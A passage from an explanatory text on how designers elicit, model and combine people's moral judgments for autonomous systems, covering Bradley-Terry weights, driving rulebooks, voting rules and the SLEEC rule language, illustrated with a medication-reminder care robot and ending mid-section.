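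*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the model with three imaginary patients and 100 people judging each pair. Suppose 63 people choose patient A over B, 72 choose A over C, and 58 choose B over C. If A's score is set to 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C, which predict 64, 71 and 59 choices. The match isn't exact because the model has three results to fit but only two numbers to adjust, since only the ratios between scores matter.

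Scores for whole patients don't help with a patient nobody has judged. Designers therefore usually give each option a weighted sum of its factors, *s*, and compare the sums with the logistic model:

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with *p* = e^*s*. One more unit of a factor multiplies the odds of being chosen by e^weight, so a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds and a weight of 0 does not change them. The size of a weight depends on the unit, so 0.1 per year of life gained is the same as 1.0 per decade.

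A weight measures how reliably a factor changes people's choices, so a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that people consider the factor very important. If 95 of 100 people would give the kidney to the younger of two otherwise identical patients, age gets a large weight, even if all 95 think it matters only slightly.

### One grave harm against three inconveniences

Suppose a nurse's choices give a weight of 2.0 to a grave harm and 0.8 to an inconvenience, with higher totals being worse. A man has refused his insulin at night. If the robot does nothing, he will end up in hospital, which is one grave harm. If it phones for help, it will wake his daughter, bring a nurse across town and keep him up until two. These three inconveniences add up to 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, which is 0.4 more than the grave harm. The model's chance that the nurse lets him go to hospital is

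1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 0.60

Under a priority order that puts grave harms first, she would never do this. The gap widens as the inconveniences pile up:

| Inconveniences | Their total weight | Chance of accepting the grave harm, with weights | Same chance, with a priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | More than 0.99 | 0 |

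Based on the table, the designers can test whether informants use weights or a priority order by keeping the grave harm fixed and asking about one inconvenience, then two, then five, then ten. If a nurse is weighing them, she will accept the grave harm more often as the number rises. If she follows a priority order, she will accept it only by mistake, and no more often with ten inconveniences than with one. The designers should also shrink the harm, from a hospital stay to a headache to something she wouldn't notice. A nurse who stops protecting the man once the harm is small enough has a threshold in her priority order.

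The designers can then fit both forms to some of her answers and see which better predicts the rest. The priority order needs an error rate for this, because a single slip would otherwise refute it. The designers should fit each nurse separately before pooling the answers, because a pooled chance of 0.60 could mean that every nurse wavers, or that six in ten would always let the man go to hospital and four in ten never would.

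A nurse who won't accept one grave harm to avoid ten inconveniences may still be using weights, with the harm counting more than ten times as much as an inconvenience. Weights can reproduce a strict order exactly if each rule counts only as kept or broken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) does this for driving rules by giving each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. Four rules in a strict order get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The lower three add up to 7, so breaking the top rule is always worse than breaking all the others. But if repeated violations each counted, breaking the bottom rule eight times would be as bad as breaking the top rule once. The designers of a robot that will never cause more than three or four inconveniences at once may not need to know whether people use weights or a strict order.

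### Weights that only break ties

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm picks the swaps, and several sets of swaps may produce the same number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues used people's judgments to choose among these sets.

They first asked 100 people online to name four features of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. People named age 80 times as a feature to consider, health-related behavior such as diet or drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. Dependents came fourth with 18 mentions, and the researchers kept the top three. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. Freedman and colleagues also note that more people might have accepted a factor such as criminal record if the survey had asked about it directly.

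They then turned each factor into two levels, which makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 choices. The Bradley-Terry scores were:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
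| 70 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

An algorithm that maximized the total score would give one kidney to the patient at the top rather than save four of the patients in the second row, since 4 × 0.236 is less than 1. Nobody in the survey had endorsed that, because every question compared only two patients. Freedman and colleagues therefore gave the number of transplants strict priority. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

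They ran 20 simulations of five years each. About 62% of the patients got a match with or without the scores. When the scores were used, the highest-scoring kind of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. The scores affected almost only the pairs in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, because these are the hardest to match.

The researchers then replaced the scores with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993, which kept the ranking but made the gaps tiny and equal. The results hardly changed. When two solutions differ by a single patient, only the ranking of the two patients matters. The sizes of the scores can matter when solutions differ by more patients, such as when one saves the patients in the top and bottom rows and another saves two from the third row. The first solution has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 against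 0.206), but the second does under the evenly spaced ones (1.996 against 1.993). Such choices were evidently too rare in the simulations to make much difference. The result is reassuring for a system that uses weights only to break ties, but it doesn't apply to a robot that uses them to decide whether to phone a nurse.

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They would want doctors, patients and other stakeholders to take part before anyone used such scores in a real exchange.

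### Priority orders on the road

Engineers of driverless cars have tested priority orders against people's choices. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method that nuTonomy used to specify how its cars should behave. In a rulebook, each rule measures how badly a trajectory (the car's path over time) violates it. A rule against hitting people might measure the energy of the impact, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will at least slow down.

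The rulebook ranks the rules by priority. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. When all the rules are ranked in a single sequence, the trajectory that violates the top rule less is better, and each lower rule matters only if the trajectories tie on every rule above it. Engineers can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, which leaves some choices open, or rank them equally and combine them in a weighted sum within the priority order.

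Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested a 14-rule rulebook against people's judgments. They made simulated videos of cars driving through 92 traffic situations in different ways. Sixty-five experienced drivers in North America watched pairs of videos of the same situation and chose the more reasonable driving, giving 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. Experts had written the rulebook without seeing these answers, while the researchers fitted other models to part of the data and tested them on held-out situations.

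| Model | Agreement with the crowd's preference |
|---|---|
| Expert rulebook | 78.4% |
| Logistic weights | 79.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% |
| Median human participant | 84.1% |

The researchers used a small decision tree for the 118 pairs that the rulebook couldn't rank. The difference in accuracy between the rulebook and the logistic weights is well within the variation from one test to the next. Both did poorly where the drivers were most divided (57.4% for the rulebook and 54.3% for the weights) and well where they nearly all agreed (86.8% and 90.4%). Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether people were following priorities or weighing considerations.

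Individual pairs are more informative. In one, the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks staying on the correct side higher, so under a strict order the near miss is better. All 14 people who judged this pair chose straying onto the wrong side instead. As with the vitamin tablet, very little of the higher norm is at stake. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold, which designers could learn from data.

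Weights failed on a different pair, in which the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of 34 people, 29 thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable, but the logistic weights and the random forest both favored hitting the pedestrian. The rulebook can't make this mistake because its top rule is to avoid pedestrians. These two pairs, out of 1,682, show how each form can fail but not how often. They suggest a mixed design, with strict priority for the most serious harms and thresholds or weights for the rest.

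Designers can also fit the order itself to people's choices, but there are too many orders to try them all. Chang and colleagues count more than 10³⁵ for their 19 rules. They put the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, and rank the groups. Starting from a default order, their program swaps groups whenever this brings the rulebook closer to people's choices, and stops when no swap helps.

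On the Reasonable Crowd data, which allowed tests of five of the groups, the default order matched people's choices 80.9% of the time. Fitting a separate order to each traffic situation, with the safety-critical rules always first, raised this to 86.0%. But each situation has only about 18 pairs and 24 possible orders, so part of the gain may come from fitting noise.

In one situation, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. Under the default order, the car swerves to keep its distance, but most people wanted it to stay on course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The program matched this choice by ranking predictable driving above keeping a distance. Chang and colleagues recognize that the rules may be missing a factor for who is responsible. A fitted priority order can hide such an omission. If nurses' choices about the robot seem to require a different order for every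 patient, the designers should look for a missing factor before accepting the orders.

### Predicting choices from values

If people's general values predicted their choices, we could ask about those values instead of about individual cases, which would take much less time. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an app that lets families share their locations. A father worried about his daughter's first trip to the park alone asks the app to share her location when she gets there. He also asks it not to share her location between 3 and 5 p.m., when he will be in a meeting. If she reaches the park at 4, the app can't follow both instructions.

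The 396 participants, recruited online, played either a parent or an eight-year-old child. Each divided a pie chart among friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility to show how much each value mattered in general. They also made a chart for each instruction they wrote, showing how much it supported each value. When two of their instructions conflicted, they moved a slider toward the one they preferred. The model favored the instruction whose chart was closer to the general one.

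This way of comparing charts can go wrong. Suppose safety takes up 30% of someone's general chart, 20% of the chart for one instruction and 50% of the chart for the other. On safety alone, the model favors the first instruction because 20% is closer to 30%, even though safety has a larger share of the second instruction's chart.

The participants produced 1,067 conflicts. They preferred the newer instruction 65.5% of the time, and more often chose an instruction to do something than one not to do it. Adding information to the model improved its predictions as follows:

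| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Which instruction was newer, and who was answering | 68.4% |
| The same, plus values | 75.1% |
| The same, plus whether each instruction was to do or not to do something | 77.6% |
| All of these | 77.9% |

Values help on their own, but they add only 0.3 percentage points once the model includes the type of instruction. Kayal and colleagues don't describe a test on new conflicts, so the model could be less accurate on those. The preference for newer instructions is also uncertain, because the newer one was always on the right of the slider and the researchers counted neutral answers as votes for it.

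The participants were adults imagining family life, so real parents and children might answer differently. Still, the study gives little support for replacing questions about refused medicines with a questionnaire about autonomy and safety.

### Inferring weights from behavior

Designers could also watch what nurses do. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz present an algorithm that takes a set of norms and a record of someone's behavior, and computes weights for the norms' relative importance. The norms are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or eventually happen. The algorithm works in settings where chance affects an action's outcome. An agent could then use the weights to plan its own actions.

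This approach infers people's priorities from their choices. If a nurse could respect a patient's refusal or prevent a harm, but not both, and she prevented the harm, then preventing it presumably mattered more to her. Observing many such choices can narrow down how much more. Cases in which she could have satisfied both norms provide much less evidence of which she puts first.

Inferring weights or priorities from choices assumes that the person observed knew about both norms, could have complied with either, and chose reasonably well by her own standards. If she chose badly, her mistakes will look like values. A nurse who leaves a refused tablet on the bedside table may be respecting the patient's choice, or she may have six other patients waiting. The algorithm can distinguish these explanations only if its data include the other patients. If a norm is missing from the list, such as a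 hospital policy against waking relatives at night, the weights fitted to the other norms will reflect its influence.

Observing nurses' behavior avoids relying on their guesses about what they would do. But that behavior reflects present conditions and may include habits the nurses wouldn't defend. It also includes no examples of a robot facing a refusal, and people may want a robot to act differently from a nurse. Designers should therefore show the nurses the inferred weights, or preferably what the robot would do with them in a few cases, and ask whether they agree.

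### Whether moral factors add up

Shelly Kagan objects that moral factors often don't simply add up, because the difference one factor makes can depend on the others. This objection applies to all these weights and to the interview method of changing one factor at a time. If a nurse changes her verdict when the man becomes confused, the designers learn that confusion matters in that case, but not whether it matters equally in others.

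Designers can check whether two factors interact by asking about all four combinations of them. Suppose 50% of nurses would have the robot phone when a lucid man refuses insulin, and 90% would when he is confused, so the odds rise from 1 to 9. If the factors don't interact, confusion should also multiply the odds by nine when he refuses a vitamin, raising 10% for a lucid man to 50% for a confused one. If the figure stays at 10%, the factors interact. The check has to use odds because a logistic model measures effects as multiples of the odds.

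Freedman and colleagues' scores allow a similar check. If the factors' effects add up in the logistic model, heavy drinking should multiply every patient's score by the same number. For a 30-year-old, it multiplies the score by 0.10 without skin cancer and 0.15 with it. For a 70-year-old, it multiplies the score by 0.16 without skin cancer and 0.12 with it. These numbers are fairly close, so an additive model is a reasonable approximation for the group as a whole. But the factors could interact in opposite ways for different people, and the averages would hide this.

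A designer can answer Kagan by adding a new factor, "critical and confused", with its own weight. The formula is still a sum, and it can now reproduce the nurses' answers. But the number of weights grows quickly. Ten factors have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples, and each needs enough cases to estimate its weight. The formula also becomes harder to interpret, because each factor no longer has a single weight that a nurse could inspect. Kagan's point still matters because nobody can know which combinations need their own weight without asking about them.

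### Models that follow people's reasoning

Participants in the kidney interviews often used thresholds and other shortcuts that a simple weighted sum describes poorly. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that allows for these shortcuts. It first converts each factor into points, using a separate learned curve for each factor and each person, and then combines the points to choose between the patients. For example, a person's curve for dependents might jump between zero and one child and then stay flat.

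Cousins and colleagues also worked out when such a model is justified. Their main conditions are:

- Swapping the order of the two options doesn't change the choice.
- The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances for A over B and B over C.
- The effect of changing two factors together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

With one further technical condition, they prove that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she assigned points to each factor separately and added them up. If the points also rise in proportion to the amount of the factor, the result can be ordinary logistic weights. A threshold violates only this proportionality assumption, so a person can use thresholds and still add up points. An interaction between factors violates the third condition, which is where Kagan's objection applies. Cousins and colleagues relax that condition by letting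 one or more factors change the curves for the others.

They tested the model on 15 and 40 participants from the two studies in which people judged kidney patients over several sessions. They also created five simulated people who used rules from the interviews. One of these gave a point for gaining more years of life, a point for having any dependents and a point for waiting more than six years, with some random error. The researchers fitted each model to 70% of a person's choices and tested it on the rest:

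| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic weights | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Cousins and colleagues' model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The new model predicts real people's choices about as well as plain weights do. This is partly a limit of the test, because people's answers on close pairs are unstable and most models will get the easy pairs right. The model did better than plain weights on simulated people, which shows that it can help when someone uses thresholds, but the researchers had built those thresholds into the simulation.

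The model's main advantage is that people can see how it reaches its predictions. For one participant in the first study, it showed that having any dependents mattered far more than having a second one, and that years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. Logistic weights captured neither pattern but were nearly as accurate for this participant (76% against 78%), so a designer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to suspect an interaction. A decision tree showed that the effect of years gained depended on whether the patient had dependents, but it was only 70% accurate.

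Different models can fit the same choices, so a plausible curve that matches someone's choices doesn't prove that she reasoned that way. The care robot's designers could fit both logistic weights and the two-step model to a nurse's verdicts, find the cases where their predictions differ, and ask her about those cases next. They could also show her the curves. If the curve for repeated refusals flattens after the third, they can ask whether she really thinks a tenth refusal should count for no more than the third.

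## Combining informants who disagree

Fitting a model to each nurse's answers gives the designers one model per nurse, but the robot can respond in only one way when a man refuses his insulin. The designers could ask the nurses to vote, though voting suits only some kinds of disagreement.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Informants can disagree about the facts, about which factors count, or about how much a factor counts. They can also agree on all of these, as far as anyone can tell, and still give different verdicts. Follow-up questions help designers find out which kind of disagreement they have:

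| Disagreement about | Example | Question that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | One nurse thinks the dose can wait until morning, and another doesn't | What will happen if he skips it? State the correct answer, then ask for the verdict again | Ask a pharmacist |
| Which factors count | One informant gives weight to religious reasons for refusing, and another ignores them | Two cases that differ only in his reasons | Discuss it, then decide which factors the robot may use |
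| How much a factor counts | Both count danger, but one needs more of it before overriding him | Raise the danger step by step until the verdict changes | Vote or compromise |
| The verdict alone | They give the same facts, factors and weights but different answers | Ask again a week later, then ask for reasons | Look for a missing factor, then vote or leave it to a person |

Voting works best for disagreements about weights, because informants who accept the same factors can compromise on intermediate weights. A majority can be wrong about a question of fact, and it could vote to include a factor that the robot should never use, such as the patient's religion. A disagreement about the verdict alone may just be noise, since people in the repeated kidney surveys often contradicted themselves on close pairs.

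### Letting models vote

Once each informant has a model, the models can vote on the informants' behalf, even at three in the morning. Each model ranks the robot's options, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Under the Borda rule, an option earns one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose a patient, a nurse and the patient's daughter rank three responses to a refusal:

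| Voter | Accept the refusal | Phone for help | Give the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nurse | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Daughter | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

All three have different first choices, so counting only first choices would produce a tie. The Borda rule selects phoning for help because nobody ranks it last.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, used this rule to design an algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers offer it surplus food, its staff choose an organization such as a food pantry to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. Staff often chose whichever organization was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer, but it could mean longer drives for volunteers.

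The final algorithm contained 23 models: three for staff, eight for recipient organizations, six for volunteers and six for donors. Lee and colleagues left out the people who ate the food, because they generally didn't know how the service worked and the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organizations represented them.

The researchers had drawn eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons, from which a program learned weights. Most then wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each factor. Fifteen people completed the whole process. At the end, the researchers showed them both models and every test case on which the two disagreed. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their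 own rules. One of the five chose his own rules even though they matched only 76% of his answers to new questions, while the learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

The elicitation method also affected which priorities people expressed. One staff member prioritized poverty and income when writing rules but travel time when comparing pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more practical.

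Almost all the participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors put themselves last or joint last. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organization had 3.

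### What the food algorithm changed

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the staff's. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organization gets them all.

| Measure | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organizations that got the fewest | About 5% | About 20% |
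| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread donations more evenly without lengthening the drives. This was possible partly because staff tended to choose organizations they had dealt with recently, which were not always the closest. The simulation applied only some of the constraints on the staff, such as opening hours, so the comparison may overstate the algorithm's advantage. The researchers had not yet tried the algorithm in daily use.

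The organizations that staff had favored would lose the most. One had received 59 donations in five months, while the algorithm gave no organization more than 20. People who eat the food had no vote of their own, so the process could miss anything they cared about that the employees didn't know. One volunteer was unhappy with how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food. She considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped build it, but she trusted the organization less after seeing the staff's models.

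Comparing models corrected a factual mistake that a vote between staff and volunteers would not have corrected. According to *WeBuildAI*, staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives. One staff member concluded that she had mostly been hearing from volunteers who complained.

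### Averaging 1.3 million voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine and fitted a set of weights to each visitor's choices. They averaged the weights in advance because a driverless car can't apply 1.3 million sets of weights in a split second. In an unavoidable accident, the car would score each option with the averaged weights and take the one with the highest score.

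On 3,000 test cases, this choice matched a Borda vote based on the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, once the individual models are averaged into one, the option with the highest average score wins under every common voting rule. The method of combining people still matters, because the averaging combines them before any voting rule is applied.

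One advantage of averaging weights over a Borda vote is that an option's score doesn't depend on which other options are on the list. In an example of a Borda vote from the same paper, two voters rank five options, and one option beats the runner-up by 6 points to 5. If the designers remove two options that neither voter ranked first, the runner-up wins by 3 points to 2. A care robot that used the Borda rule could therefore change its response because the designers had deleted an action it would not have taken anyway.

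However, each visitor had answered only about 14 questions. In simulations with 20 voters, 30 answers per voter identified the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%. Visitors may also have been poorly informed or careless. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out in the average.

### Averaging away an objection

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to a minority. They imagined a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group sharing the same weights. Think of each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If the angle between the two arrows is θ, the groups disagree on θ ÷ 180° of all pairs. The averaged arrow lies between them, at an angle φ from the majority's, where

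tan φ = *α* sin θ ÷ (1 − *α* + *α* cos θ)

and *α* is the minority's share of the population. The minority gets its way in φ ÷ θ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins least when the groups differ most. It would do even worse under a majority vote on each case, losing every dispute. Feffer and colleagues also consider people who misreport their weights to influence the result. The majority can always exaggerate enough to bring the average back to its own view, and whenever both groups settle on a stable strategy, the majority wins every dispute.

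Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone could manipulate the food algorithm this way, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions, but they haven't tested this. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends Noothigattu and colleagues' method to other voting rules and adds that people shouldn't be able to gain by voting several times.

Another way to treat a minority proportionately is to pick one person at random for each decision and follow that person's weights. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. But the robot might respect a man's refusal one day and override the same refusal the next. Designers can avoid this problem when a decision can be divided. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way to allocate public money in which citizens deliberate, then an algorithm gives each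 voter a virtual budget to spend on projects. This lets a minority get some of the money, but a decision such as whether to give a patient an injection can't be divided.

The best argument for averaging is that people make mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues quote Vincent Conitzer and others, who suggest that a combined view may be morally better than any individual's because personal errors cancel out. Averaging also stops one stubborn informant from blocking a rule that everyone else accepts.

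But errors cancel out only if they point in different directions. If most nurses underestimate how frightening it is to have a robot hold your arm, averaging their answers with those of a few patients will preserve most of the mistake. The patients' objection becomes a slightly lower weight on force, and nobody can tell from the weights that anyone objected. An average can also be worse than either view it combines. If one informant wants the robot to phone the daughter at 10 p.m. and another wants it to wait until 8 a.m., averaging their answers would have it phone her at 3 a.m.

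Designers can reasonably average small differences in the weights that people in similar positions assign. They shouldn't average when the people who object would bear the harm. In that case, they should find out why those people object and consider making the objection a fixed limit on the robot.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Voting can go wrong even if every informant is consistent. Suppose three informants agree that the robot may override a refusal only if the medicine is critical and the user is confused. They then judge one case:

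| Informant | Is the medicine critical? | Is the user confused? | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

One majority says that the medicine is critical, and another says that the user is confused. By the rule they all accept, the robot should then override the refusal, but a majority says it shouldn't. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If each informant were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views about the two conditions, three informants would produce this pattern in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%, and the figure would approach 25% for a very large group. Real opinions aren't random, so these numbers only show that the problem need not be rare.

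The designers could apply the rule to the informants' majority answers on the conditions, or have the informants vote directly on the verdict. Voting on the conditions gives the robot reasons it can state and apply to other cases, while voting on the verdict avoids an action that most informants oppose. If the designers store all the majority answers together, the robot's instructions will contradict each other.

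Before choosing, they should check whether the informants disagree about facts. If a pharmacist confirms that the medicine is critical, C must accept both conditions and will favor the override, so the majorities agree. If the pharmacist says it isn't critical, all three will oppose the override. The problem remains if "critical" is partly a value judgment about how much harm is too much. Overriding a refusal is a serious step, so in that case the robot should do it only if both ways of voting support it, and should otherwise phone for help.

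### Merging rules instead of verdicts

Informants who state rules may disagree only because one of them has left out an exception. Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, present an algorithm for this situation. It takes "if, then" rules from several stakeholders, together with background facts about what can't be true at once, and works as follows:

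1. Put everyone's rules into one set.
2. Find a specific rule and a more general one that demand incompatible actions whenever the specific one applies.
3. Restrict the general rule to cases where an extra condition of the specific rule is false.
4. Repeat until no such pair remains.

In their example, a police robot in a supermarket sees a child smoking where smoking is illegal. One stakeholder's rule is to call the police about any illegal activity. Another's is to alert the parents if a child is responsible. The stakeholders agree that the robot shouldn't do both. The second rule has an extra condition, that the person is a child, so the algorithm changes the first rule to "if there is an illegal activity and the person is an adult, call the police". The second rule stays the same.

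Ozaki and colleagues define six conditions for an acceptable merger. For example, the final rules must not contradict each other, every rule must derive from a stakeholder's rule, and some part of each stakeholder's rule must survive. They prove that the algorithm meets all six if the original rules aren't circular, none repeats what the others already imply, and none conflict outright. If one stakeholder always wants the police and another always wants the parents, the algorithm has no extra condition to use, so the stakeholders have to talk.

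Suppose another stakeholder adds that the robot should call the police if the child is unsupervised. The original rule about calling the police already implies this, so the algorithm rejects the set of rules. Ozaki and colleagues suggest deleting redundant rules beforehand. But if the designers delete the new rule and the algorithm then restricts the police rule to adults, the robot will alert the parents of an unsupervised child, which is what the stakeholder wanted to prevent. Merging the first two rules before adding the new one avoids the problem.

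The algorithm also assumes that whoever stated the general rule forgot the exception. Suppose a patient says "if I refuse a medicine, leave me alone", and a nurse says "if he refuses a critical medicine, phone me". The algorithm restricts the patient's rule to non-critical medicines. If he meant it to cover critical ones above all, the algorithm has overridden him just because his rule was more general. The designers should show him the merged rule and ask whether he accepts it.

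Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre proposed another approach in 2019. Their advisory system, Jiminy, represents each stakeholder by a set of norms and uses formal argumentation, in which arguments can attack and defend one another. For example, the patient's argument for leaving him alone and the nurse's argument for giving insulin attack each other. If a doctor adds that his blood sugar is already low, that defeats the nurse's argument and the patient's stands. If comparing arguments doesn't resolve the conflict, Jiminy combines the stakeholders' norms to see whether new arguments emerge. As a last resort, it applies rules about whose view takes priority in that context. Someone has to write those rules, so resolving the hardest disagreements still requires deciding who has authority.

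Stakeholders can also negotiate. Aydogan, Kafali and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, describe a software agent that represents a party's requirements as values, such as patient safety or privacy, and proposes changes to a set of norms to promote those values. In an experiment, people reached better agreements, and did so faster, with this agent than with a simpler program. They also found it more collaborative and, in some settings, more transparent. The experiment compared two programs, so it doesn't show that the patients and nurses whom negotiators represent would accept the outcome. Negotiation also favors people who can wait for better terms, and a patient who needs care may not be able to wait.

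### Discussing, deferring or not deploying

Deliberation works best for disagreements about facts and about which factors matter, because informants can correct one another and explain why something matters. Feffer and colleagues cite arguments that discussion combined with voting leads to better outcomes than voting alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that polarized groups may need a public forum, but they haven't tested one. In a care home, patients may not want to contradict the nurses they depend on, so designers should also ask the patients privately.

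When a decision mainly affects one person, people don't need to agree on a rule because each can have separate settings. One patient could tell the robot to phone his daughter after any refusal, and another could tell it not to phone anyone about vitamins. Separate settings can't resolve a conflict over a shared resource, such as a kidney or a carload of food. They also don't determine what the robot should do if a patient who chose his settings while lucid later becomes confused, so designers need to ask him before that happens.

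A person who makes the final decision can use knowledge that the model lacks. The food algorithm recommends 12 organizations, shows how each stakeholder group ranked them, and lets a staff member choose. Almost all participants approved of this arrangement. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know which organization loves peaches and makes peach pies. But human judgment also produced the unequal distribution that the algorithm was meant to correct, and staff could bring that inequality back by ignoring the recommendations.

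If informants can't agree on any acceptable rule, designers can remove the ability that causes the conflict, such as giving injections. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, include this step in their process for developing agents. If changing the abilities and rules still doesn't produce a stable combination, they consider it valid and necessary to halt development. But without the robot, a man who lives alone may have nobody to remind him about his insulin, so the designers should compare the robot with the care he would otherwise get and ask him which he prefers.

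## Writing the rules in a formal language an agent can apply

A rule that both the nurse and the patient accept may still be too vague for a robot to apply. "If it's important, give it soon" doesn't specify how to recognize an important medicine or how many minutes "soon" allows. In a formal language every word has one fixed meaning, so the designers have to define both terms before the robot encounters a refusal.

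### Events, measures and time limits

Engineers and lawyers at the University of York developed the SLEEC language for rules with exceptions. Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, explain it with a firefighting drone. The designers first list what the drone can detect and do, then write rules using only the items on that list:

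- An event happens at a particular moment, such as an operator starting the camera or the drone sounding its alarm.
- A measure is a value the drone can look up at any time, such as whether a person is nearby. It can be true or false, a number, or a step on a scale such as light, moderate and strong wind.

A basic rule has the form "when this event happens, and this condition holds, then do that". For example, when the camera starts and a person is nearby, the drone must sound its alarm within two seconds to warn them about the filming. An "otherwise" clause gives a fallback if the required action fails, so a drone with a broken loudspeaker flies home instead. A rule can also ban an action, but only for a stated time, so that no ban permanently disables an ability. "Unless" introduces a defeater, a condition that overrides the rule's usual response. When the defeater applies, the rule requires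 the defeater's own response, or nothing if it has none.

### The medication rules, line by line

Townsend and colleagues combine their four English rules into two SLEEC rules, each with one exception. This is the rule for critical medicines, with shortened names:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `when Refusal and medicineCritical` | The user has refused a critical medicine |
| `then GiveAndCall within 1 minute` | The robot gives it and calls support "immediately", which the designers set at one minute |
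| `unless urgency < medium` | The exception applies if the urgency is low |
| `then GiveAndCall within 2 hours` | The robot has up to two hours to do the same |

Changing `medium` to `high` in the third line would give medicines of medium urgency the two hours that the English version allows. To make the robot wait for two hours, as in the English version, the designers could ban `GiveAndCall` for that time and have a timer trigger a second rule afterwards.

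The other rule covers medicines that are not critical:

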